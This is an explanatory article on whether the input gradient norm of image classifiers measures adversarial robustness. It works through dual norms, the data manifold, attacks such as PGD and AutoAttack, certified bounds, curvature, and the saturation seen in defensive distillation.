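# The input gradient norm as a measure of robustness, and what it misses outside the data manifold

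## What are the input gradient and the data manifold?

The input gradient of a neural network is the vector of partial derivatives of the network's loss or output with respect to each coordinate of its input. The length of that vector, the gradient norm, measures how fast the loss or output changes when the input moves slightly. Researchers often use it as a proxy for robustness, meaning resistance to small, deliberately harmful changes to the input, because computing it takes only one forward and one backward pass through the network. How well it measures robustness depends partly on the geometry of the data. Real images fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs, and training provides no examples from the rest.

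### Scores, loss and margin

A classifier takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and returns K scores, one per class. It predicts the class with the highest score. CIFAR-10, for example, is a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as planes, cars and birds, so K is 10. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so d is 3,072.

The softmax function turns the scores z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

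$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −log p_y, where p_y is the predicted probability of the correct class y. Suppose there are three classes with scores 3, 1 and 0, and the first is correct. The probabilities are then 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, and the loss is 0.17.

The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, before the softmax. In the example, it is 3 − 1 = 2. The prediction is correct if the margin is positive and wrong if it is negative. When the margin is zero, the input is on the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. The loss does not change in proportion to the margin. Multiplying every score by ten changes no predictions, but it raises the margin in the example to 20 and lowers the loss to about two billionths.

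### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), after finding that an imperceptible change to a test image could make a network misclassify it. An adversarial example for a correctly classified input x is usually defined as a point x + δ that the network assigns to a wrong class, where the size of δ is at most ε. The number ε is the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on how the size of δ is measured.

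The size of δ is usually measured by its L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single coordinate, or its L2 norm, which is its Euclidean length. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a practical reason for using the L∞ norm. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel, which discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, and a sensible classifier should not react to changes too small to be stored. Common budgets are rather larger than that. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested most CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 in L∞ or 0.5 in L2, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

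These two budgets allow different perturbations. An attacker who shifts all 3,072 coordinates by the full 8/255 produces a perturbation of L2 length 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. An attacker with the L2 budget can move a single coordinate by half its range, which the L∞ budget does not allow. Neither norm models human perception perfectly, as Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, but each makes the attacker's power explicit.

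### The input gradient, worked on two variables

If a network with two input coordinates computes f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + 4x₂, its partial derivatives are 2x₁ and 4, so its input gradient at the point (1.5, 0) is (3, 4). A step of 0.01 along the first coordinate raises f by about 0.03, and the same step along the second raises it by 0.04. f rises fastest along the gradient, in the direction (0.6, 0.8), where a step of 0.01 raises it by about 0.05. That rate, 5 per unit of distance, is the L2 norm of the gradient, √(3² + 4²) = 5. A step of the same size at right angles to the gradient barely changes f.

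An attacker with an L∞ budget can raise f by more, about 0.07, by moving both coordinates by 0.01 at once. The rate is now 7, which is the gradient's L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The gradient norm that matches the attacker's budget is called the dual norm. It is the L1 norm for an L∞ budget and the L2 norm for an L2 budget.

All of this holds only close to the point. At (0.5, 0) the gradient is (1, 4), because the slope along x₁ depends on the input. Curvature is how fast the gradient changes as the input moves, and second derivatives measure it. Here it is 2 along x₁ and zero along x₂.

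The input gradient of a CIFAR-10 network has 3,072 entries, and backpropagation computes them all at once. It differentiates the loss with respect to the image while the weights stay fixed. Training uses the same algorithm to differentiate the loss with respect to the weights.

It matters a good deal whether "the gradient" belongs to the loss or to the scores. Croce and Hein write out the input gradient of the cross-entropy loss as a weighted sum of the input gradients of the scores. Because the probabilities add up to one, their formula simplifies to a sum over the wrong classes j:

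$$\nabla_x \text{loss} = \sum_{j \ne y} p_j \left(\nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y\right)$$

When p_y is close to one, every weight in this sum is close to zero. So a very confident network can have a tiny loss gradient at a point where its scores and margin change steeply.

### Two attacks and one defence

The gradient norm is only useful as a measure of robustness if it agrees with how the network performs under attack. Researchers usually check this with two attacks. Each gives a robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget.

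Projected gradient descent (PGD) extends the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack by Goodfellow and colleagues that moves every coordinate by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. PGD takes many smaller steps. In the version described by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), the attack starts from a random point within the budget, computes the input gradient of the loss there, and moves each coordinate a small distance according to the sign of its entry. If the result falls outside the budget, the attack projects it back to the nearest allowed point, then repeats the process. PGD therefore uses gradients from points all along its path, whereas the gradient norm is usually computed only at the data point. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack 100,000 times around each of several images and found that the final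 losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that no method relying only on gradients would do much better. PGD remains the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack because PGD can fail without any obvious sign, such as when its fixed step size is badly chosen or the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an input as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other using a loss that does not change when all the scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses no gradients, which helps against gradient masking, where gradients are small or uninformative although adversarial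 examples exist nearby. AutoAttack was tested on 49 published models without random components. It found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one of them, and for 13 the drop exceeded ten percentage points. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) notes that AutoAttack is still a popular benchmark. The robust accuracy it reports is an upper limit on the true value, since a stronger attack might break more inputs.

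Adversarial training is the main defence. Mądry and colleagues state it as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner part of adversarial training finds the perturbation that raises the loss L most, and the outer part adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the perturbed inputs. In practice, PGD approximates the inner part. For CIFAR-10, training used seven PGD steps of size 2 within an L∞ budget of 8, on the 0–255 pixel scale. The resulting network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, against 95.2% for a normally trained network of the same wide design. Its accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. When Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on a CIFAR-10 model from the same work, its accuracy was 44.0%. Gradient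 norm regularization, a related defence that takes less compute, skips the attack and penalizes the gradient norm at the training points.

### The data manifold and its directions

Almost every possible setting of 3,072 colour values looks like static. Researchers commonly assume that the few settings that form photographs lie on or near a surface of much lower dimension, called the data manifold. A k-dimensional manifold is a set that looks like flat k-dimensional space up close. For example, a curled sheet of paper is a two-dimensional manifold in three-dimensional space. According to *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022), a number of empirical studies support the assumption for natural images, though the manifold's exact properties remain unknown.

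At each point on the manifold there are k independent tangent directions, along which a small step stays close to the surface. For an image these are the slight changes that leave it looking like a real image. The other d − k directions are perpendicular to the surface and lead away from it. They are the normal directions, and "off-manifold" means the same thing. (A long enough straight step along a tangent direction also leaves a curved surface, so the distinction is cleanest for small steps.)

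Any input gradient g splits in exactly one way into a tangent part and a normal part. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, write this with a matrix P that projects onto the tangent directions at x, so that the tangent part is Pg and the normal part is g − Pg. The two parts are perpendicular, and Pythagoras' theorem applies:

$$\|g\|_2^2 = \|Pg\|_2^2 + \|g - Pg\|_2^2$$

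If the gradient is again (3, 4) and all the data lie on the horizontal axis, the tangent part is (3, 0) and the normal part is (0, 4), which accounts for 16 of the 25 units of squared length, or 64%. If the data instead lie on a line rising at 45 degrees through the same point, the tangent part is (3.5, 3.5), the normal part is (−0.5, 0.5), and the normal share is only 2%. The gradient and its norm are the same in both cases, so the norm includes the normal part but does not show how large that part is.

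The squared norms of the on-manifold and off-manifold parts add up to the squared norm of the whole gradient only for the L2 norm. In the 45-degree case, the L1 norms of the parts are 7 and 1, while the L1 norm of the whole gradient is 7. Since L1 is the dual norm for L∞ budgets, one cannot simply divide the dual norm into an on-manifold and an off-manifold share for those budgets.

Even a gradient unrelated to the data would have some tangent part. As a baseline, Bordt and colleagues note that a random vector in d dimensions has a fraction of roughly √(k/d) of its length in any k-dimensional subspace, or k/d of its squared length. When k is far below d, a random direction is mostly normal to the subspace.

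### How researchers estimate the manifold

Nobody has a formula for the set of natural images, so every measured tangent or normal part relies on an approximation. The simpler method is principal component analysis, or PCA, which finds perpendicular directions in the data and ranks them by how much the data vary along each. Keeping the first k gives a flat k-dimensional subspace. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) applied PCA to CIFAR-10 and found that 98 components account for 90% of the variance and 216 account for 95%. The average variance along the first 216 directions is about 250 times that along the remaining 2,856.

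This is good evidence that the data are concentrated, but weaker evidence about where the manifold lies. The value of k depends on the chosen cut-off, and more than doubles when the cut-off moves from 90% to 95%. PCA also gives the same flat set of directions for every image, which *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) calls likely too simple for most real datasets. For example, a circle is one-dimensional, but PCA needs two components to represent points on it. Photographs also vary little in the directions PCA discards, but they may still vary slightly.

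An autoencoder can approximate a curved manifold. It consists of two networks trained together, an encoder that compresses an image into k numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the image from them. The decoder's possible outputs form the approximate manifold. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) finds the manifold's tangent directions near an image by encoding the image, slightly changing one of the k numbers, decoding the result, and recording how the output changes. Repeating this for each number gives vectors that span the local tangent space.

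*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that the result would be exact for an autoencoder with no reconstruction error. For a real autoencoder, it is an approximation. Shamir and colleagues compute their tangent space at the rebuilt image rather than the original. The value of k is again a design decision. If k is too small, the rebuilt images lose detail. Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that their k may be too high. Bordt and colleagues report that the best image generators of this kind need a k close to d. At k = d, every vector counts as tangent, so the split leaves nothing outside the tangent space.

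| Estimate for CIFAR-10 | k, out of 3,072 | Tangent share of a random vector's squared length |
|---|---|---|
| PCA, 90% of variance (Melamed and colleagues) | 98 | 3.2% |
| Autoencoder, planes and cars only (Shamir and colleagues) | 128 | 4.2% |
| Autoencoder, whole dataset (Bordt and colleagues) | 144 | 4.7% |
| PCA, 95% of variance (Melamed and colleagues) | 216 | 7.0% |

On any of these estimates, more than nine in ten of the independent directions open to an attacker are normal to the manifold, and attacks on ordinarily trained networks use them heavily. The gradient norm includes those directions, since the full input gradient at a data point has components along all 3,072. But the norm reduces those components to a single length, and it describes slopes only at the data point, while the attacker can move anywhere within the budget. A small norm at data points may therefore not mean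 that the network is safe in every nearby direction.

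## Why should a small gradient norm mean a robust network?

The argument for using the gradient norm is that a smooth network behaves almost like a linear function close to a data point. If that holds across the whole perturbation budget, the gradient at the data point determines the most an attacker can achieve, so we can calculate this limit without running an attack. The limit applies to perturbations in every direction, both normal and tangent to the data manifold.

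### The largest change within a budget

Let g be the input gradient of the loss L at a data point x. For a small perturbation δ, the first-order Taylor expansion is

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g\cdot\delta, \qquad g\cdot\delta = \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

An attacker with an L∞ budget of ε can move each coordinate by up to ε, independently of the others. To increase the sum the most, the attacker moves each coordinate i by the full ε in the direction of the sign of gᵢ. This adds ε|gᵢ| per coordinate, for a total of ε times the L1 norm of g. The fast gradient sign method takes this step.

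With an L2 budget, a longer move in one coordinate leaves less for the rest. The dot product equals ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂ cos θ, where θ is the angle between g and δ. The attacker therefore does best by pointing δ along g, and gains ε‖g‖₂. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, state the general rule for a budget on the Lp norm of δ:

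$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} g\cdot\delta = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1$$

For the gradient (3, 4), this gives the rates found earlier, 7 for an L∞ budget and 5 for an L2 budget. Under an L1 budget, which limits the total change over all coordinates, the rate is 4, because the attacker does best by changing only the steepest coordinate.

### From slope to distance

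A higher loss is not yet a misclassification. For that, the margin m has to fall to zero. The same expansion applies to the margin, so the largest drop within a budget ε is about ε‖∇m‖_q. Setting the drop equal to the margin gives an estimate of the distance to the decision boundary:

$$\text{distance} \approx \frac{m(x)}{\|\nabla_x m(x)\|_q}$$

If the margin is 2 and its gradient is (3, 4), the boundary is about 0.4 away in L2 and 0.29 away in L∞.

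With more than two classes, the class with the second-highest score does not always have the nearest decision boundary. Suppose one wrong class trails by 2 and the gradient of that score gap has norm 1, while another trails by 3 with a gradient norm of 6. Dividing each gap by its gradient norm gives estimated distances of 2 and 0.5, so an attacker should target the class with the lower score. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) computes this ratio for every wrong class and takes the smallest. It then moves the input to the estimated boundary, recomputes the gradients there, and repeats until the predicted class changes.

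On the image classifier GoogLeNet, DeepFool needed perturbations averaging 0.19% of the image's L2 length. The fast gradient sign method needed 4.7% to fool the network on 90% of images. The comparison is somewhat biased in DeepFool's favor because DeepFool minimizes L2 length and the sign method does not. DeepFool is also not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

For a linear score w·x + b, the gradient is w everywhere and the expansion has no error. The largest change in the score is exactly ε‖w‖_q. The decision boundary is a flat surface, and the ratio is the exact distance to it (for several classes, the smallest of the ratios). The loss needs a little more care, because cross-entropy is curved even when the scores are linear. For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, Goodfellow and colleagues derived the worst-case loss under an L∞ budget, which in terms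 of the margin is

$$\log\left(1+e^{\,\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - m}\right)$$

The fast gradient sign method finds this worst case exactly, but the first-order formula underestimates how much the loss rises. With a margin of 2 and ε‖w‖₁ = 0.96, the loss rises from 0.127 to 0.303, an increase of 0.176, while the formula predicts an increase of 0.114.

### Why many small changes add up

Take a linear score with 3,072 weights, one for each coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image, each of size 0.01 and with either sign. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 8/255, about 0.031, matches every sign. Each coordinate changes the score by only 0.0003, but the changes all push the same way:

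$$3{,}072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96$$

If a coin toss instead decides whether each coordinate goes up or down by 8/255, the average change in the score is zero, and its standard deviation is √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017. The attack changes the score 55 times as much as typical noise of the same size. Fewer than one random draw in a million would move the score by more than 0.09.

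The gap between worst-case and random changes widens with dimension because the effects of d aligned changes add up in proportion to d, while those of d random changes mostly cancel, so their sum grows only as √d. If the weights are equal in size, the ratio is √d, or about 388 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph, which has 150,528 coordinates. If they differ, the ratio under an L∞ budget is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which is at most √d. The ratio is also about √d under an L2 budget, because a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√d with the gradient and so achieves only that fraction of the worst case.

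Robustness to random noise is therefore weak evidence of robustness to attack, and training on noise is a weak defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained several networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and attacked them with the fast gradient sign method at an L∞ budget of 0.25. An undefended network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images. A network trained on images with a random ±0.25 added to each pixel still misclassified 86.2%, while a larger network of the same type, trained adversarially, misclassified 17.9%.

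### From double backpropagation to the linear explanation

The idea of keeping input gradients small is two decades older than the term "adversarial example". In *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, Drucker and Le Cun (1992) wanted networks to do better on data outside the training set. They reasoned that a small change to an input should not change the output, so they added a penalty on the input gradient to the training loss. The method is called double backpropagation because one backward pass finds the input gradient and a second differentiates the penalty with respect to the weights.

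Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear, whereas some researchers had speculated that extreme nonlinearity was the cause. Engineers favour nearly linear components because they are easier to train. One example is the ReLU, which passes positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A nearly linear function of thousands of inputs has the weakness shown in the worked example. As evidence, Goodfellow's group cited the success of an attack based on a linear approximation against networks that are not linear. With an L∞ budget of 0.1, the attack gave a convolutional network an error rate of 87% on a rescaled version of CIFAR-10.

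That shows the slope at the data point is a good guide for attackers, but not that the network stays linear all the way to the adversarial example. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this directly on ReLU networks, which divide the input space into regions and are exactly linear within each. It found that images and their adversarial versions lay in different regions, and that the line between them crossed more regions than a line in a random direction. It concluded that this falsifies the linear explanation's basic assumption. The result does rule out exact linearity, but the gradient norm can be useful without it. The slope can change little along a path that crosses many regions, and then the first-order estimate is still close.

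Simon-Gabriel and colleagues linked the old penalty to the newer defence. Suppose training minimizes the average of the loss on a clean image and the loss on a one-step adversarial version of it. To first order, this is the same as minimizing

$$L(x) + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_q$$

So one-step adversarial training approximates regularizing the gradient norm, using the dual of the norm that bounds the attack. For L2 attacks, this is close to double backpropagation, which penalizes the squared L2 norm of the gradient.

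They checked the approximation by training small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, one-step attacks and PGD, each at several strengths. Each penalty gave almost the same results as the attacks it matched. The average loss gradient norm nearly determined how often an attack changed the prediction, whichever training method was used. This is good evidence for the first-order account at the budget they used, 0.5% of the pixel range. The common budget of 8/255 is about six times larger, and a linear approximation is more likely to be inaccurate there.

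### What a guarantee requires

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, replaced the approximation with a proof. Along the straight line from x to x + δ, the total change in the gap between the correct score z_y and a wrong score z_j is the sum of the gap's slopes. The slope at each point is at most the dual norm of the gap's gradient there. So the wrong class can catch up only if the length of δ times the average of this norm along the line is at least the original gap.

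The attacker chooses the line, so the proof replaces the average with the largest gradient norm anywhere within some radius R of x. The prediction cannot change if, for every wrong class j,

$$\|\delta\|_p \le \min\left\{\frac{z_y(x)-z_j(x)}{\max_{\|u\|_p\le R}\|\nabla z_y(x+u)-\nabla z_j(x+u)\|_q},\; R\right\}$$

R appears a second time because the proof applies only within that radius. One can choose the R that gives the best guarantee. A larger R covers a larger region but may include steeper gradients. For linear classifiers the gradient is the same everywhere, so the bound equals the exact distance.

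A one-dimensional example shows how far the guarantee can differ from the simple ratio. Suppose that shifting the only input by r changes the margin to 2 − r − 1.5r². At the data point, the margin is 2 and the gradient norm is 1, so the estimated distance is 2. But the slope steepens as r grows, and the margin reaches zero at r = 0.87, less than half the estimate. The largest gradient norm within a radius R is 1 + 3R, and the best choice, R = 2/3, gives a guaranteed distance of 0.67, which is below the true distance.

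Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, keep the gradient at the data point and add a second quantity, ω(ε), the largest error of the linear approximation over perturbations of size ε. In terms of the margin, an input is safe within ε if

$$\frac{m(x)-\omega(\varepsilon)}{\|\nabla_x m(x)\|_q} \ge \varepsilon$$

In the example, ω(ε) is 1.5ε², and the condition holds for ε up to 0.87, which is the true distance. For smooth networks, ω depends on curvature. *The Signed Geometry of One-Shot Recourse* (2026) also uses curvature to bound the error of the simple ratio, provided the gradient does not get close to zero nearby.

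These quantities are hard to compute. Hein and Andriushchenko could bound the largest nearby gradient only for networks with one hidden layer, and left tight bounds for deep networks as an open problem. Finlay and Oberman estimate ω by sampling, so for real networks their formula is a heuristic rather than a certificate.

Another option is a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on the gradient norm over all possible inputs. It needs computing only once, but a steep slope anywhere, even far from the data, weakens the guarantee for every image. In Hein and Andriushchenko's tests, guarantees from a global limit were between 13% and 69% as large as the local ones. Training can lower the constant considerably. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) reports estimates of 1.32 for a regularized CIFAR-10 network and 13.70 for an undefended one.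 However, those estimates come from test images, and the gradient could be larger elsewhere.

### Gradient norms and image size

In the linear example, the worst-case change grows in proportion to d if the weights stay the same size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues pointed out that weights are normally smaller when d is larger. Engineers initialize a neuron's weights randomly, with variance inversely proportional to its number of inputs, to keep signals from becoming too large or too small as they pass through the layers. A typical weight in a neuron connected to d pixels is therefore about 1/√d. The L1 norm of the gradient is about d × 1/√d, so it grows as √d instead of d.

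Their main theorem extends this to deep networks before training, under these assumptions:

- Each ReLU is active half of the time, independently of the weights.
- The neurons form layers, and no path from input to output crosses the same layer twice.
- Weights have mean zero and variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to the neuron. They are independent between layers and uncorrelated within a neuron.
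- Every pixel has an equivalent set of paths to the output. This holds exactly for fully connected networks and nearly so for convolutional ones, apart from the edges of the image.

In the proof, the gradient of a score with respect to one pixel is a sum over the paths from that pixel to the score. Each path whose ReLUs are all active contributes the product of its weights. Squaring this sum makes the cross terms cancel on average. Each path then leaves a product with one factor of 1/n per neuron, which is 2/n from the squared weight times 1/2 from the ReLU.

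That product is also the probability that a random walk backwards from the score follows that path, if each step chooses evenly among the neuron's inputs. Every walk ends at some pixel, so the probabilities add up to one. The expected squared L2 norm of the score's gradient is therefore 1, regardless of depth, width or image size. When this is spread evenly over d pixels, each entry of the gradient has a size of about 1/√d, and the L1 norm grows as √d.

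An attacker with an L2 budget gains just as much from larger images, because the L2 length of a perturbation that changes every pixel by a fixed amount grows as √d while the L2 norm of the gradient stays constant.

The theorem does not cover residual networks, whose shortcut connections break the assumption about weights. It also does not cover trained networks, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested those experimentally. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained networks of similar structure and equal parameter count at each size. The average L1 norm of the loss gradient on test images still grew as √d, and the networks became more vulnerable, although their accuracy on unperturbed images did not depend on image size.

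Copying pixels adds no information, and a network could in principle average the copies and be no more vulnerable. Networks trained normally did not learn to do this. PGD adversarial training reduced the growth in vulnerability and, at high enough strength, removed it, but accuracy began to fall at about the same strength.

In the same experiments, gradient norms fell on the training images during training but rose on the test images, and the gap grew in proportion to √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that, away from the training points, networks tend to return to the gradients they had before training. If so, a norm measured on training images will overstate the network's robustness.

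Later work supports the link with image size but has not settled its cause. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) proves a lower limit on the gradient norm for convolutional networks with random weights, whereas the earlier theorem gives an average. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank high-resolution photographs to several sizes and found that attacks became easier as resolution rose, for both standard and robustness-enhanced networks. They also found that each class of photographs occupied a rapidly shrinking share of the input space as resolution rose. This does not fit some theories that attribute the effect to the data, which assume that each class spreads widely through a high-dimensional space. The study does not establish how far the network architecture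 is responsible.

### Variants of the measure

Researchers use "gradient norm" for several quantities. The norm of the loss gradient is the easiest to relate to training, and the norm of the margin gradient appears in the distance estimate. Other versions use a norm of the Jacobian, the matrix whose K rows are the input gradients of the K scores. Its Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Its spectral norm is the largest L2 change in the scores per unit of L2 change in the input.

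The table gives all four for a two-class, two-input network that assigns probability 0.99 to the correct class. The columns differ only in the input gradients of the two scores.

| L2-based measure | Both (3, 4) | (3, 4) and (4, −3) | (3, 4) and (−3, −4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss gradient norm | 0 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Margin gradient norm | 0 | 7.07 | 10 |
| Frobenius norm of the Jacobian | 7.07 | 7.07 | 7.07 |
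| Spectral norm of the Jacobian | 7.07 | 5 | 7.07 |

In the first column, both scores rise and fall together, so to first order no small perturbation changes the prediction, even though both Jacobian norms are large. A large spectral norm may therefore reflect only changes that all the scores share. A small spectral norm does imply a small margin gradient, because the gradient's L2 norm is at most √2 times the spectral norm.

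Hein and Andriushchenko avoid this problem by penalizing the squared norms of the differences between class gradients, averaged over all pairs of classes and all training points. On a 32-layer network for CIFAR-10, the perturbations found by their attack were two to three times larger with this penalty than with weight decay or dropout, though accuracy was slightly lower. In Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' comparison, however, strong versions of this penalty reduced accuracy more than penalties on the loss gradient did for the same robustness.

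All four norms depend on the scale of the network's scores, so none of them is a distance. Multiplying every score by ten changes no predictions, but it makes the margin gradient and both Jacobian norms ten times larger and can shrink the loss gradient almost to zero. Finlay and Oberman explain one form of gradient masking by noting that shrinking the gradients does not help if the gap to misclassification shrinks with them. Dividing the margin by the norm of its gradient cancels the scale, so this ratio compares two networks more fairly than any of the norms alone.

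## When is the gradient norm a faithful measure?

Dividing the margin by its gradient norm gives a good estimate of the distance to the decision boundary only if the network is nearly linear across the whole perturbation budget and the gradient norm corresponds to the norm that limits the attacker. Using the loss gradient also requires a loss that has not saturated. A large gradient is proof of vulnerability only if the slope stays steep all the way to the boundary.

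### The network must be nearly linear across the budget

Let m be the margin at the data point, g the dual norm of the margin's gradient there, and C an upper limit on the curvature, so that a move of length s changes the gradient by at most Cs in the dual norm. An attacker who moves away from the data point in a straight line can lower the margin at a rate of at most g to begin with, and at most g + Cs after a distance s. Adding up these rates over a path of length r gives the largest possible drop:

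$$\int_0^r (g + Cs)\,ds = gr + \tfrac{1}{2}Cr^2$$

So no perturbation of length r changes the label while

$$m - gr - \tfrac{1}{2}Cr^2 > 0$$

Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, solve this for the safe distance:

$$r_{\text{safe}} = \frac{\sqrt{g^2 + 2Cm} - g}{C}$$

With several classes, they take the smallest result over all the wrong classes. In the earlier one-dimensional example, where m is 2, g is 1 and C is 3, the formula gives the true distance of 0.87 because the curvature equals its maximum along the whole path.

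When C is close to zero, the safe distance is close to m/g. The relative gap between them depends on Cm/g², which grows as g shrinks, so for a given m and C, m/g is least reliable where the gradient is smallest and the network looks most robust. With m = 2 and C = 3, cutting the gradient norm from 1 to 0.1 raises m/g from 2 to 20 but the safe distance only from 0.87 to 1.12. Even a gradient of zero guarantees a safe distance of only √(2m/C), or 1.15.

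The opposite mistake is to use curvature without the gradient. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) examines a published robustness certificate that does this. In the paper's counterexample, the gradients at three data points average to zero, although none of them is zero. According to the certificate, perturbations of length up to 0.03 raise the loss by at most 0.0001, but one of length 0.01 raises it by 0.0023.

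Computing C is difficult because it has to cover every direction, including those normal to the data manifold. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, derived a computable bound on the curvature of networks with smooth activation functions, and used it to certify networks and as a penalty in training. Entesari and colleagues compute their bound layer by layer. A curvature bound gives a safe distance at least as large as the one from a Lipschitz constant L when C ≤ 2L(L − g)/m.

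ReLU networks have no finite C, because their gradient jumps at the borders between linear regions. Suppose the margin stays at 2 until the input has moved 0.01, then falls at a rate of 100 per unit of distance. The gradient and all second derivatives are zero at the data point, but the label changes at a distance of 0.03.

Finlay and Oberman's condition avoids this problem by replacing Cε²/2 with ω(ε), the largest error of the linear approximation, which exists whether or not the network is smooth. (For smooth losses they set ω(ε) = Cε², twice what the derivation above requires, so their version is valid but looser.) They compared this bound with a simpler one, the margin divided by a Lipschitz constant, and with the smallest perturbations that four attacks found. The distances below are L2 averages for CIFAR-10 networks.

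| Training | Mean gradient norm | ω(0.5) | Lipschitz bound | Bound using ω | Distance found by attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.05 | 1.80 | 0.006 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Adversarial, L∞ budget 8/255 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

For the two defended networks, the local gradient and ω together account for most of the distance the attacks found. But for the ordinary network, the linear approximation is so poor at a distance of 0.5 that the bound is useless.

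They estimated L and ω with the sampling method from CLEVER, an earlier robustness score, and this method can miss the worst perturbation. For one network with a weak gradient penalty, their bound implied an error rate of at most 25.7% at an L∞ budget of 2/255, but the attacks raised the error rate to 41.6%.

### The loss must not be saturated

With two classes, the probability of the correct class is p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) and the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). Differentiating gives

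$$\|\nabla_x \text{loss}\| = (1-p)\,\|\nabla_x m\|$$

Multiplying every score by five raises a margin of 2 to 10 without moving the decision boundary. The margin gradient becomes five times larger, but the factor 1 − p falls from 0.12 to about 0.000045, so the loss gradient becomes more than 500 times smaller. Dividing every score by ten instead also shrinks the loss gradient, by 62%, because the margin gradient falls by a larger factor than 1 − p rises. A small loss gradient can therefore come from very large or very small scores, without any change in robustness.

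The margin alone is also an unreliable measure of robustness. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that a large margin is uninformative unless the network is also known to have a small Lipschitz constant, because an ordinary network can lose a large margin over a short distance.

The best-known case of saturation is defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). The method divides every score by a number T, called the temperature, before the softmax. They trained a network at a high temperature and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the training images. They then trained a second network of the same design to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature. They set the temperature back to 1 when using the second network on new images.

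For fixed scores, a higher temperature makes the probabilities less sensitive to the input. Papernot and colleagues expected the trained weights to keep this low sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1, and their results seemed to support this. The success rate of an existing attack fell from 95% to under 0.5%, and they reported that the gradients used to build adversarial examples shrank by a factor of 10³⁰.

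However, the scores change during training. A network whose scores are divided by 100 can reach the same probabilities by learning scores 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner measured this on MNIST in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016). The absolute values of the ten scores added up to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at temperature T = 100. Once the temperature returned to 1, the softmax was saturated.

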